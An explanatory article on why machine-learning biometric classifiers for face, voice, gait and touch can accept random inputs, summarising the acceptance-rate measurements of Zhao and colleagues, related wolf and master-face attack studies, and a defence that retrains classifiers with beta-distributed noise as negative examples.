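# Defending biometric classifiers against random inputs: out-of-distribution rejection, query limits and the cost to genuine users

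## Why a biometric classifier can accept random data

Biometric authentication checks a person's identity from a bodily trait, such as a face or fingerprint, or a habit of movement, such as gait or the way they swipe a touchscreen. Many systems use machine learning, in which software learns from examples to tell one user from everyone else. Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, found that such systems can accept random numbers, often at a higher rate than the systems' reported error rates would suggest. In a random-input attack, an attacker submits random data in the hope of passing as a chosen user. Defences exist, but making a system stricter may also cause it to reject genuine users.

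### From a sample to a decision

A verification system checks one claimed identity at a time. When someone claims to be Alice, the system compares their input with the data it holds from her enrolment, when she supplied samples of her face, voice or swipes. Software converts each raw sample, such as an image or a touch trace, into a feature vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. Engineers choose some features by hand, such as the direction of a swipe. Neural networks produce others. FaceNet, a face recognition model, turns an image of 160 by 160 pixels into 512 numbers, none of which has an obvious meaning on its own.

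The simplest method stores one feature vector for Alice, her template, and accepts any new vector within a set distance of it. *Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems* (Inuma, Otsuka and Imai, 2009) describes verification in this form. Most machine-learning systems instead train a binary classifier for each user, which learns from labelled examples to sort feature vectors into two classes. Alice's samples make up the positive class, and samples from other enrolled people make up the negative class. The classifier scores each new vector, and the system accepts the vector if its score passes a threshold.

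The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of the genuine user's samples that the system wrongly refuses. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other people's samples that it wrongly accepts. Testers measure both on samples kept out of training. A stricter threshold lowers the FPR and raises the FRR, so developers often report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal. At an EER of 0.03, the system refuses 3% of genuine samples and accepts 3% of samples from other people. The international standard on biometric performance testing (ISO/IEC, 2021) instead uses the terms "false non-match rate" and "false match rate" for one-to-one comparisons, and treats the performance of a whole verification system separately.

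An FPR of 3 per cent is the chance that an intruder gets in by presenting their own face to the sensor, which researchers call a zero-effort attack. Inuma and colleagues objected in 2009 that the assumption behind it was "clearly so far from reality", since a real attacker would try to do better. The ISO/IEC standard excludes the measurement of error rates for people who deliberately try to subvert the system, so a vendor who tests by the standard and publishes a low false match rate is making no claim about such attackers. People still apply the figure more widely. For example, *Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication*, a 2020 survey, counts naive brute force, meaning untargeted guessing, among the zero-effort attacks that the usual tests represent.

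### An attacker behind the sensor

In the attack Zhao and colleagues describe, a program bypasses the camera or touchscreen and submits data straight to the interface that normally receives sensor data. That interface may be on a remote server or in a secure enclave (a protected part of the user's device). Security engineers call this an injection attack. Checks at the sensor for a live person can't stop it, because the attack skips the sensor.

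Some of these interfaces take raw inputs and compute the features themselves. Others expect a finished feature vector, for good reasons. Even a 60-by-60-pixel colour image needs about 10.8 kilobytes uncompressed, whereas 512 features can fit into 512 bytes. Raw sensor readings can also reveal more about a person than the check requires, and sometimes enough to track them. Finally, a system that authenticates continuously in the background often decides on the average of several feature vectors, so the device only needs to send that average.

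On a server, a configuration mistake may expose such an interface to outsiders. On an Android phone, a developer tool called Monkey Runner can play back a programmed series of inputs, and earlier research showed that a compromised touchscreen component can inject touches.

The attacker knows the input length, the range of values each entry may take, and the account name. They do not need to know which biometric or what kind of classifier the system uses, and they have no samples from the target or anyone else. Keeping the input length secret would be a weak defence, because designers rarely treat it as sensitive and a sound system should not depend on hiding it.

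The attacker learns only whether the system accepts or rejects each input. If the system also returned its score, the attacker could alter an input step by step and keep each change that raised the score, a method known as hill climbing. Without the score, the attacker submits a new random input after each rejection.

Zhao and colleagues rebuilt systems from published research and did not attack commercial ones, so it is hard to say how many deployed systems look like this. They argue that their design resembles real ones, citing a patent application for face verification and a company that sells face-feature extraction as a separate service, which a developer could connect to a classifier hosted elsewhere.

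### The acceptance region

Suppose the designer rescales each of n features to run from 0 to 1. Every possible feature vector is then a point in the n-dimensional unit cube, [0,1]ⁿ. Write f for the trained classifier together with its threshold. The acceptance region is the set of all points that the system would accept as the given user:

A = {x ∈ [0,1]ⁿ : f(x) = accept}

A random-input attacker draws x uniformly from the cube. The chance that a uniform draw lands inside a region is the region's volume divided by the volume of the cube, and the cube has volume 1. Hence

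Pr[f(x) = accept] = Vol(A)

This volume, abbreviated AR, equals the attacker's chance of success on one attempt. The average number of attempts needed is 1/AR, which is two if AR is 0.5 and a thousand if it is 0.001. This calculation does not apply to an attacker who must submit raw inputs, because the features of random images or touch traces do not spread evenly through the cube. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure this attacker's chance of success separately, as the raw acceptance rate (RAR).

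Suppose a system uses a single feature. All of the user's samples lie below 0.5, everybody else's lie above it, and the classifier's boundary is at 0.5. The classifier makes no mistakes on either group, so FRR and FPR are both zero. But it also accepts half of all random inputs, so an attacker gets in after two tries on average.

Two existence results in the same paper support this more rigorously. Both rely on the perceptron, an early learning algorithm that always finds a flat boundary separating two classes if one exists. The weaker result is that a classifier can have FRR and FPR of zero and still have an acceptance region of non-zero volume. The volume is non-zero because a flat boundary that leaves a sample strictly on the accepting side also leaves a small neighbourhood of that sample there. The user's samples alone would have no volume, since they are finitely many points.

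The accepted region can even have a volume of at least one half, again with both error rates at zero, however many features there are. Suppose the user's first feature is always above 0.5, everyone else's is always below it, and the remaining n − 1 features can take any values. A perceptron that starts with its boundary at 0.5 on the first feature makes no errors, so training leaves the boundary there and the perceptron accepts half the cube. Adding features does not reduce this share, because the boundary depends only on the first one.

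Zhao and colleagues concede that their construction is contrived. Real data rarely separate so neatly, and the researchers chose the starting boundary to suit the construction. The results prove that a classifier can have low error rates and still have a large acceptance region, but they don't show whether this happens in practice.

### Almost all of the space is empty

The one-feature example misleads in one respect. There the user's own samples spread over half of the range, so a system that accepts half of it is not being careless. With hundreds of features the user's samples occupy next to nothing. To estimate how much, divide the range of each feature into B equal bins and let αᵢ be the number of bins that the user's samples fill on feature i. The volume of the user's own region is then roughly

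R⁺ = (α₁/B) × (α₂/B) × … × (αₙ/B)

If the samples fill at most half of the bins on each of the n features, R⁺ is at most 2⁻ⁿ. For 50 features, that is less than 10⁻¹⁵.

Zhao and colleagues computed this for a set of face images of 100 people, using the 512 FaceNet features. On average, the user's own region took up 5.8 × 10⁻⁹⁸ of the cube, and the region of the other people's samples took up 1.3 × 10⁻⁵⁵. These figures are, if anything, too large, since they count the whole span between the lowest and highest value on each feature, including gaps. A region can be this small without being narrow on any single feature. One that covered just under 65 per cent of the range of every feature would have about the same volume as the user's region. The classifiers trained on these data accepted between 1 and 78 per cent of the cube, depending on the type of classifier.

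A uniformly random vector practically never lands among the samples of the user or anyone else, so whether it is accepted depends on how the classifier treats regions without training data. Training does not determine this, because a learning algorithm adjusts its boundary to reduce errors on the examples it has, and accepting or rejecting an empty region does not change those errors. On one feature of the face data, split into 100 bins, the user's samples filled 35 bins and those of ten other people filled 50, with some overlap, which left 24 bins empty. Accepting values in those 24 bins added no training error. A linear classifier, for example, divides the whole feature space in two and accepts everything on one side of the boundary, however far it is from any face in the training data.

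This is also why the FPR is a poor guide to the AR. Testers compute the FPR from other people's samples, so it describes the classifier's behaviour in a region of about 10⁻⁵⁵ of the cube. The AR depends almost entirely on the rest, so a low FPR does not imply a low AR. In their conference talk, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the FPR does indicate an attacker's success if the attacker's inputs have the same distribution as biometric data.

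### When the user varies a lot, or the others vary little

A classifier can accept too much of the space that contains no samples, and how much it accepts should depend on how the samples are spread. If the user's samples vary widely, the acceptance region must be larger to cover them. If other people's samples vary widely, the boundary must stay closer to the user's samples, because accepting anyone else's is an error. If other people's samples are tightly clustered, the classifier can exclude that cluster and still accept the rest of the cube.

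Real data mix these influences, so Zhao and colleagues made artificial data in which they could vary one at a time. They simulated 50 users with 50 features each. Every user had an average value for each feature, and the samples scattered around it in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. On these data they trained four kinds of classifier:

- a linear support vector machine, which places a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes
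- a radial support vector machine, which does the same with a curved boundary
- a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees
- a deep neural network.

They held the acceptance threshold at 0.5 and repeated each run 50 times.

One experiment fixed the standard deviation of every feature at 0.2 for 49 users and raised it from 0.05 to 0.35 for the remaining user. That user's FRR and FPR rose only slightly, but the AR climbed towards 1, meaning the system would accept nearly any vector as that person. This happened with all four classifiers. The averages over all 50 users hardly changed, so an assessor who looked only at those would have missed the problem.

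The other experiment fixed the single user's standard deviation at 0.2 and changed everyone else's, again between roughly 0.05 and 0.35. When the others varied less than the single user, that user's AR was high even though both error rates were minimal. The AR fell as the others' variation increased. A designer cannot control how much real people vary, but can add artificial negative examples with as much variation as needed, which is the basis of the retraining defence.

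A bigger user base does not appear to bring enough variety on its own. Going from 25 simulated users to 150, in steps of 25, slightly lowered the AR and slightly raised the FPR, the latter because two people are more likely to resemble each other in a larger group. The small effect may be partly because the number of negative examples always matched the number of positive ones, so a larger population meant fewer samples from each person, not more negative data overall. Zhao and colleagues allow that a larger share of negative samples might shrink the acceptance region, but they kept the classes balanced because an unbalanced training set can make a classifier look more accurate than it is. Their talk lists the effect of unbalanced data among the open questions.

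The agreement between four quite different classifiers is good evidence that the spread of the data matters whatever the algorithm. But the choice of algorithm can matter a great deal too. On the real face data, the same samples gave an AR of 0.01 with the radial support vector machine and 0.78 with the random forest. The simulated features were also independent of one another and bell-shaped, which real features may not be.

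If a system keeps learning after enrolment, anyone who can add more varied samples to a user's training data should be able to enlarge that user's acceptance region. Zhao and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it.

### Where the older assumptions hold

One reassuring claim in the literature before 2020 was that a random input's chance of success is exponentially small in the number of features. Zhao and colleagues trace this claim to a 2014 analysis by Pagnin and colleagues of "blind brute force", in which the attacker submits random vectors of whole numbers. The claim is sound for the systems that analysis covered, which accept a vector only if it lies within a fixed distance of the stored template. For example, a matcher that requires each of 50 features, scaled from 0 to 1, to lie within 0.1 of the template accepts at most 0.2⁵⁰ of possible inputs, or about 10⁻³⁵. A binary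 classifier has no such limit, because it can accept points at any distance from the user's samples.

The other answer was that the chance of accepting random data follows from the FPR. Zhao and colleagues cite, among others, *Hill-Climbing and Brute-Force Attacks on Biometric Systems* (Martinez-Diaz, Fierrez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2006) for this view, but that paper makes a narrower claim about fingerprint matchers that compare minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. Martinez-Diaz and colleagues estimate that at an FPR of 0.10 per cent, brute force needs 1,000 attempts on average if the attacker sends templates from real fingers. They add that random synthetic templates would need more attempts, because the FPR comes from tests with real ones, so the FPR overstates the danger from random data for their matcher.

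For face recognition, Galbally, Fierrez and colleagues (2009) similarly estimate in *Hill-Climbing Attack to an Eigenface-Based Face Verification System* that a brute-force attack needs one divided by the FPR comparisons, or 10,000 at an FPR of 0.01 per cent. Their matcher scores the correlation between a new face and stored templates, and they note that an efficient brute-force attack requires a database of thousands of real samples. Inputs from such a database follow the distribution of biometric data, so the FPR is the right number to use. An attacker with only a random number generator can have a better chance of success against a binary classifier.

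Even for distance-based matchers, this reassurance applies only to inputs that really are random. Inuma and colleagues studied "wolves", inputs that match unusually many users' templates, including inputs that no human body could produce. The wolf attack probability is the success rate of the best possible wolf, averaged over all users. In matchers with one fixed threshold, it can far exceed the FPR. It is also an upper bound on the success rate of the random-input attack, because random inputs cannot do better on average than the best single input. However, finding a wolf requires knowledge of the matching algorithm, which the attacker of Zhao and colleagues does not need.

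## Measuring how often random inputs are accepted

A tester can estimate the volume of a trained classifier's acceptance region by the Monte Carlo method, drawing many random vectors and counting how many the classifier accepts. No practical formula gives this volume, because the boundaries that classifiers learn can be very irregular. The test requires the trained models and the data behind them, but not an attack on a live service.

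### Testing with random feature vectors

Zhao and colleagues tested their rebuilt systems in this order:

1. Rescale every feature so that its lowest value in the data set becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1.
2. Split the samples, keeping 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing.
3. Pick one user as the target. Draw equal numbers of samples from all the other users, so that the negative samples together roughly match the target's in number.
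4. Train the classifier on the training samples.
5. Run the test samples through the classifier to find its FRR and FPR, and set the threshold where the two are equal.
6. Draw one million vectors, with every feature uniformly random between 0 and 1, and count how many the classifier accepts. The accepted share is the estimate of the AR.
7. Return to step 3 with the next user, until every user has had a turn as the target.

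They averaged the results over 50 repetitions to even out the effects of chance.

Recording the score of each random vector, as well as the decision, lets the tester calculate the AR at any threshold without drawing new vectors and plot it next to the FRR and FPR. Zhao and colleagues used only 100 thresholds to save storage. These were sometimes too coarse to make the FRR and FPR exactly equal, but the gap exceeded one percentage point in only one of their 16 systems.

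Tests of a working product should use the product's own threshold, since its operator may have chosen one that is stricter or more lenient than the threshold at the EER. The random vectors should also cover the full range of values that the interface accepts, because an attacker can submit values outside the range from 0 to 1 if the interface does not enforce it.

The same people supply the negative samples for training and for testing, so the classifier has already seen samples from every "attacker" it must reject. This makes the results look slightly better than they might under a stricter design that left those people out of the training data. Zhao and colleagues kept the easier design because it is the common one. They point out that it adds variety to the negative samples, which lowers the EER and probably the AR, so it does not exaggerate the weakness.

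### Testing with random raw inputs

An interface that takes images or touch traces needs a separate test. To measure the RAR, the tester generates random raw inputs, passes them through the same feature extraction and scaling as genuine samples, and counts how many the classifier accepts.

The tester first has to decide what a random input should look like. For faces, Zhao and colleagues generated 100,000 images of 160 by 160 pixels and gave every pixel a uniformly random colour. For touch, they used a continuous autoregressive process, in which each value depends partly on the ones before it, because uniformly random positions would jump about the screen in a way that no finger does. They scaled each series to fit a phone screen and gave it between 30 and 200 points and a duration of 0.5 to 2 seconds. They generated 100,000 touch inputs as well, and repeated both tests 50 times. The touch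 attacker needs to know slightly more than one who submits feature vectors, namely that the system expects a swipe.

Face systems normally detect and crop the face before computing features. Zhao and colleagues skipped this step because their noise images contained no faces. A deployed system that rejects images without a detectable face would probably stop such images before they reached the classifier. The RAR for faces therefore describes the feature extractor and classifier, and may overstate the risk to a complete system.

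### How many random inputs are enough

Suppose the classifier rejects all N random vectors. The AR may still be above zero, and the tester needs to know how large it could plausibly be. If the AR is p, the chance that N independent draws all fail is (1 − p)ᴺ. The largest p that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of this outcome satisfies

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If there are no acceptances in N trials, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/N. The bound is 0.000003 for a million vectors and 0.00003 for 100,000 raw inputs.

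A published rate of 0.00 is much weaker evidence than this, because it may be rounded. Any value below 0.005 rounds to 0.00 at two decimal places, so a classifier that accepted 4,900 of a million random vectors would still have a published AR of 0.00. An attacker would need about 200 attempts on average to get past it. If the classifier really accepted none of the million, the average would be more than 300,000 attempts. A test report should therefore give the number of acceptances and the number of draws.

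It should also give the upper bound. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the certification rules of an industry group for passwordless login, do this for ordinary false acceptances. The upper end of an 80 per cent confidence interval has to be below the limit, which is 1 in 100 or stricter depending on the level of certification. A laboratory that tests with people has to recruit them, and its trials are not independent because it compares each person's samples many times. Random vectors take almost no effort to generate, and each draw is independent of the others. A tester needs 30,000 draws without an acceptance to support a claim that the AR is below 1 in 10,000, and three million to support a claim that it is below 1 in a million.

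A million draws are more than enough to measure the AR of a classifier that accepts many random vectors. At an AR of 0.78, the standard error from the draws is about 0.0004, and differences between users or between training runs will be far larger.

### What the tests found

Zhao and colleagues used gait data from 30 people (562 features), touchscreen swipes from 35 people (27 features), face images of 100 people (512 features) and recordings of 118 speakers (1,024 features). They trained the same four kinds of classifier as in their simulations on each dataset, which gave 16 systems. The table shows the average AR of each system without any defence, with its error rate at the EER threshold in brackets. SVM stands for support vector machine.

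| Biometric | Linear SVM | Radial SVM | Random forest | Deep neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait | 0.24 (0.16) | 0.18 (0.14) | 0.03 (0.09) | 0.20 (0.215) |
| Touch | 0.49 (0.325) | 0.41 (0.265) | 0.23 (0.21) | 0.30 (0.325) |
| Face | 0.15 (0.05) | 0.01 (0.04) | 0.78 (0.03) | 0.10 (0.095) |
| Voice | 0.08 (0.03) | 0.00 (0.02) | 0.01 (0.04) | 0.08 (0.115) |

The AR is above the EER in 9 of the 16 systems, though only narrowly for touch with a random forest and face with a neural network. The clearest failure is face recognition with a random forest, which wrongly accepts 3 per cent of other people's faces but 78 per cent of random vectors. An attacker submitting random vectors would need fewer than two attempts on average.

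The touch results are less striking because those systems were also weak against ordinary impostors. They decide after a single swipe, and few users had an EER below 0.2. Earlier researchers had to average 16 swipes to reach a similar error rate on the same data. The face and voice systems are more informative, because most of their EERs are low enough that a developer might consider them ready for use. No classifier was safe for every biometric. The random forest had the lowest AR of the four classifiers on gait and touch, but by far the highest on faces.

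The raw-input results cover touch and face only. The table gives the RAR, again with the error rate in brackets.

| Raw input | Linear SVM | Radial SVM | Random forest | Deep neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch traces | 0.45 (0.325) | 0.40 (0.265) | 0.18 (0.21) | 0.32 (0.325) |
| Face images | 0.12 (0.05) | 0.09 (0.04) | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.10 (0.095) |

With the linear SVM, the face system accepted 12 per cent of noise images at an EER of 5 per cent. Even an attacker who has to submit whole images may therefore succeed at a rate higher than the EER.

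The AR and the RAR can rank classifiers in opposite orders. The random forest accepted 78 per cent of random face vectors but only 2 per cent of noise images, while the radial SVM accepted 1 per cent of the vectors and 9 per cent of the images. This happens because noise images produce features that land close together, in a region whose volume Zhao and colleagues put at about 10⁻³⁹⁰ of the cube. The RAR depends on which side of the boundary that region falls, and the AR gives almost no information about this. A system that offers both kinds of interface therefore needs both tests.

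A different group had earlier found the same weakness to raw noise. In *Explainable Black-Box Attacks Against Model-based Authentication*, Garcia, Choi and colleagues (2018) trained an SVM, a random forest and a neural network on FaceNet features of 50 people. None made a false acceptance on the held-out test images. The researchers then simulated attackers who knew 15 of the 50 usernames and submitted images of random pixels. Against the SVM, 87 per cent of the attackers were accepted as one of the users, after 22 queries on average. The figures were 73 per cent and 94 queries for the random forest, and 93 per cent and 13 queries for the neural network.

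These percentages are not RARs, because each attacker could make many attempts under several names. Most of the attackers were also accepted as the same victim. The classifiers in this experiment could only assign an input to one of the enrolled people, so they had to match the noise to someone. When Garcia and colleagues sent random-pixel images to Face++, a commercial face recognition service, none of the attackers succeeded.

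### Users whom the average hides

An average AR can make a system look safe even when one user's model accepts almost all random inputs. The voice system with a random forest has an average AR of 0.01 in the table, below its EER of 0.04, but one of its 118 users had an AR close to 1, with an EER of about 0.1 for that user's model. Two others had ARs of about 0.5 and 0.3, with EERs well below 0.1. These three users alone would produce an average of about 0.015, so they account for practically all of the printed figure, and the other 115 must have had ARs near zero.

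The gait system with a neural network shows the same problem. Its average AR stayed close to the FPR at every threshold, but some users had an AR far above their FPR. In the gait data, some users had an AR near 1 with an FPR of around 0.2. In the touch data, more than half of users had an AR above their FPR.

Even when the average AR is reported as 0.00, one user could have a high AR. An average just under 0.005 rounds to 0.00, but across 118 users the individual ARs would add up to almost 0.59, and one person could account for all of it. This does not seem to have happened with the voice system that had an AR of 0.00, since Zhao and colleagues found its users' ARs comparable to their FPRs, but a reader could not tell this from the average alone.

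Exposed users matter more when an attacker does not care whose account they open. An attacker who submits one random vector to every account can expect to open a number of accounts equal to the sum of the users' ARs. With a random forest, that is between one and two of 118 accounts for the voice system and 78 of 100 for the face system. A test report should therefore list every user's AR, or at least the highest AR and the number of users above the operator's limit.

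### Why raising the threshold may not help

Raising the acceptance threshold reliably lowers the FPR, but in many of the 16 systems it hardly changed the AR. The AR stayed nearly flat for both kinds of SVM and for some of the neural networks. On the gait data, every classifier except the random forest still accepted a substantial share of random vectors when the threshold was strict enough to reject almost all genuine samples.

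A likely reason for the linear SVM is that its score grows with a vector's distance from the flat boundary on the accepting side. One person's samples resemble each other, so their scores fall within a fairly narrow band. Random vectors scatter across the whole cube, and some can lie much further into the accepting side than any genuine sample. A threshold high enough to reject every genuine sample would still accept those vectors.

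The random forest was the only exception: its AR fell clearly as the threshold rose. Its score is the share of decision trees that vote to accept. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the trees disagree about regions without samples because each learns from a different subset of the training data, so few random vectors get a large majority of the votes. The same property makes a low threshold risky. On the gait data, the random forest's AR was well below its EER, but lowering the threshold to bring the FRR to 0.3 or less raised the AR well above the FPR.

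Sweeping the threshold shows how much a stricter setting would reduce the AR. If the AR falls steeply, the operator can weigh a stricter setting against the genuine users it would turn away. If the AR barely changes, a stricter setting turns away more genuine users and gives almost no extra protection against random inputs.

### How far the evidence reaches

All of the AR and RAR figures above come from one 2020 study of systems that its authors rebuilt from published designs. The systems' error rates for touch and voice were in line with earlier work, but there were no earlier authentication results for the gait data. Feature extractors for faces have improved a lot since FaceNet. Many recent face systems also compare feature vectors by distance instead of training a classifier for each user, and random vectors rarely pass a distance test.

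The newer attack studies described below use carefully constructed inputs and do not measure an AR or RAR, so they neither confirm nor overturn the 2020 figures. Those figures show that a system with good error rates can be highly vulnerable to random inputs, but not how common this weakness is in products today. An operator can only find out whether a particular system has it by testing that system.

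### Why a low AR does not make a system safe

The AR is a floor on the risk from anyone who can submit feature vectors. Such an attacker can always fall back on random vectors, so one who knows more should do at least as well. The most that an attacker could gain from knowledge of the system alone, with no information about the user, is the wolf attack probability (WAP). Inuma and colleagues define it as

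WAP = max over w of the average over users v of Pr[the system accepts w as v]

It is the highest acceptance rate, averaged over users, that any single input achieves. An input that is accepted as every user is called a "universal wolf".

The WAP cannot be lower than the average AR. In the face system with a random forest, a random vector passes as 78 of the 100 users on average, so at least one vector must pass as 78 or more, and the WAP is at least 0.78. An attacker who found such a vector could use it on one account after another.

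Similar reasoning shows that the WAP is at least as high as the FPR, provided that the system accepts genuine users more often than impostors. Zhao and colleagues argue that once a system's AR is below its FPR, the FPR can again serve as the baseline for an attacker's chance of success. That is reasonable for a baseline, but people often treat the FPR as the whole risk. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024), for example, equates the probability of impersonating a specific user with the system's false match rate. The FIDO Alliance is more careful and notes that its false acceptance figure gives no information about dedicated attacks.

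The WAP is harder to test than the AR because random sampling is unlikely to find the best input. Researchers who search for wolves can only show that the WAP is at least as high as the success rate of the best wolf they have found. Inuma and colleagues propose limiting the WAP by setting a separate threshold for each input.

### Inputs that match many people

*Alpha-wolves and Alpha-mammals* (2024) uses the term "dictionary attack" for an attack with a small set of samples that each match many identities. Researchers first demonstrated such attacks on small fingerprint sensors, which store several partial prints for each user, and later extended them to faces and irises. A "master face" is a face image that matches many identities. Master faces can exist because face systems do not spread people evenly through feature space, so an image whose features fall in a crowded area may match many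 people there.

Early results were strong when conditions favoured the attacker. In *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021) produced one face that matched 34.7 per cent of the enrolled people in a test where the ordinary false match rate was 3.3 per cent. The attacker in that test had the target's face recognition model and a set of faces similar to those enrolled. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the master face matched more people than the ordinary rate would predict. By that measure, 9 of 12 attacks succeeded when the attacker knew both the model and the type of face data, compared with 1 of 48 when the attacker knew neither.

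Later studies found that master faces did no better than ordinary impostors against up-to-date face systems. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, found the opposite for attackers who can buy access to the same commercial face-comparison service as the target. They allowed 5, 10 or 30 attempts and compared master faces with the same number of randomly chosen real faces. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, five attempts with master faces against an open-source model succeeded for 0.44 per cent of users in one data set, compared with 0.05 per cent for real faces. Against Amazon's service, the figures were 0.14 per cent for master faces and 0.05 per cent for real faces.

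Master faces succeeded at most 9.5 times as often as real faces, and in that case their success rate was still only 0.076 per cent, because the system had a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. The highest success rate was 12.5 per cent, with 30 attempts at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. Paik and colleagues ran these tests on stored face images and did not attack any deployed system. In their tests, a modern distance-based face matcher with a strict threshold resisted carefully built master faces far better than the worst of the 2020 classifiers resisted plain noise.

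An attacker who already holds the stored templates can do much more. *Biometric Masterkeys* (Gernot and Lacharme, 2021) studied "cancelable" templates, which a system scrambles with a secret value for each user so that it can replace them after a theft. The paper assumed that the attacker had both the templates and the secrets. One synthetic vector matched 73 per cent of 100 fingerprint templates, and another matched between 15 and 21 per cent of face templates, depending on the data set. The fingerprint system was inaccurate, with an EER of about 16.5 per cent, but even at a stricter threshold, with a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, one vector still matched 11 per cent of the templates. A database breach is a much stronger assumption than knowing the length of a feature vector, so this result is better evidence of what a wolf can achieve than of what an outsider is likely to find.

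### Attackers who know typical behaviour or learn from the answers

Some attackers have no data on their target but know how people in general behave. Zhao and colleagues describe earlier work by Serwadda and Phoha, who programmed a robotic finger with statistics on how a population swipes and tested it on touch-based authentication. The attack raised the systems' EER, a result that is hard to compare with an AR because it is not a success rate per attempt. The work shows that an attacker can use population statistics at the touchscreen itself, without access to any interface behind it.

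The query-based attack of Garcia and colleagues uses the system's accept and reject answers and needs no information about the victim's face. The attacker has their own account on the system and knows some other usernames. On the three undefended FaceNet classifiers, between 40 and 100 per cent of simulated attackers got in as another user, depending on the classifier and the version of the attack. The random forest was the weakest, with success rates of 87 to 100 per cent. Successful attackers needed about 100 to 150 queries on average. The attacker cannot choose the victim in advance, which limits the attack's use against a particular person but not against a service as a whole.

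Random-pixel images got 87 per cent of attackers past the SVM, while versions of the query-based attack got between 40 and 87 per cent past it. But the random-pixel images nearly always matched the same user, whereas the query-based attack reached a wider range of users, so its success depended less on which usernames the attacker knew. The two attacks differed most on Face++, which rejected all of the random-pixel images but accepted between 53 and 60 per cent of the query-based attackers, after about 160 queries on average.

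## Retraining the classifier with noise as negative examples

A binary classifier can accept empty parts of the feature space because it has no training examples there. Zhao and colleagues therefore scatter artificial feature vectors through the space, label them as negative and retrain. Accepting regions far from the user's samples now causes training errors, which pushes the boundary closer to those samples. Only the training data change, so users notice nothing unless the retrained classifier rejects them more often.

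### How to generate the noise

The noise comes from the beta distribution, a family of probability distributions on the range from 0 to 1. Two positive parameters, a and b, set its shape through the density

p(x) ∝ xᵃ⁻¹ (1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹

If a is below 1, the density rises without limit as x approaches 0, so values pile up at that end. If b is below 1, they pile up at 1. The mean is a/(a + b). For each user, the procedure is as follows:

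1. Compute the user's mean value m on each feature.
2. For each feature, draw a number from the beta distribution with a = |0.5 − m| + 0.5 and b = 0.5. If m is below 0.5, keep the number. Otherwise subtract it from 1.
3. Join the numbers for all the features into one noise vector. Repeat until there are as many noise vectors as samples from the user.
4. Train the classifier on equal thirds: the user's samples as positives, and other people's samples and the noise vectors as negatives.

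If the user's mean on a feature is 0.3, then a is 0.7 and b is 0.5, and the noise has a mean of 0.7/1.2, or about 0.58. About 26 per cent of the noise values lie above 0.9 and 12 per cent below 0.1, compared with 10 per cent in each range for uniform noise. The noise is therefore concentrated at both ends, especially the end far from the user. The range from 0.2 to 0.4, close to the user's mean, contains 14 per cent of the noise, while uniform noise would put 20 per cent there.

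If the user's mean is 0.7, the result is the mirror image, with a noise mean of 0.42 and the larger pile of noise values near 0. If it is 0.5, the two piles are the same size. As the user's mean approaches either end of the range, the pile at that end disappears.

Some of the noise still overlaps with the user's values on any single feature. But a whole noise vector, like a uniformly random one, almost never falls among the user's samples, so the classifier can learn to reject the noise without rejecting the user.

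### Results for random feature vectors

Zhao and colleagues retrained all 16 of their systems this way, set each threshold at the new EER and measured the AR again with uniformly random vectors.

| Biometric | Classifier | AR before | AR after | EER before | EER after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait | Linear SVM | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Gait | Radial SVM | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
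| Gait | Random forest | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Gait | Neural network | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.215 | 0.170 |
| Touch | Linear SVM | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.325 | 0.340 |
| Touch | Radial SVM | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Touch | Random forest | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Touch | Neural network | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.325 | 0.375 |
| Face | Linear SVM | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.050 | 0.065 |
| Face | Radial SVM | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
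| Face | Random forest | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Face | Neural network | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.095 | 0.065 |
| Voice | Linear SVM | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Voice | Radial SVM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Voice | Random forest | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Voice | Neural network | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.115 | 0.090 |

The AR fell in 14 of the 16 systems and was already 0.01 or less in the other two. The average across all 16 fell from 0.21 to 0.02. The biggest change was in the face system with a random forest, which accepted fewer than 1 in 200 random vectors after retraining, with no change in its EER.

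Retraining mostly had little effect on genuine users. The EER stayed the same in ten systems, fell in three and rose in three. With a linear SVM, refusals of genuine users rose from 5 to 6.5 per cent for faces and from 32.5 to 34 per cent for touch. The largest rise was for touch with a neural network, from 32.5 to 37.5 per cent, or one more refusal in every 20 genuine attempts. If an operator had to keep the FPR at its old level in one of these three systems, it would refuse genuine samples at the new rate or, more probably, a higher one.

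All three systems that improved were neural networks. Zhao and colleagues had attributed the face network's high error rate to a shortage of training data, so the extra examples may have helped by adding to that data, but the researchers did not test this.

After retraining, the AR is below the FPR in every system according to the paper's results section, and in 15 out of 16 according to its introduction, but its table supports only 14. The two exceptions use a linear SVM, with an AR of 0.11 against an FPR of 0.065 for faces, and 0.06 against 0.03 for voice. An attacker would still need only about nine attempts on average against that face system.

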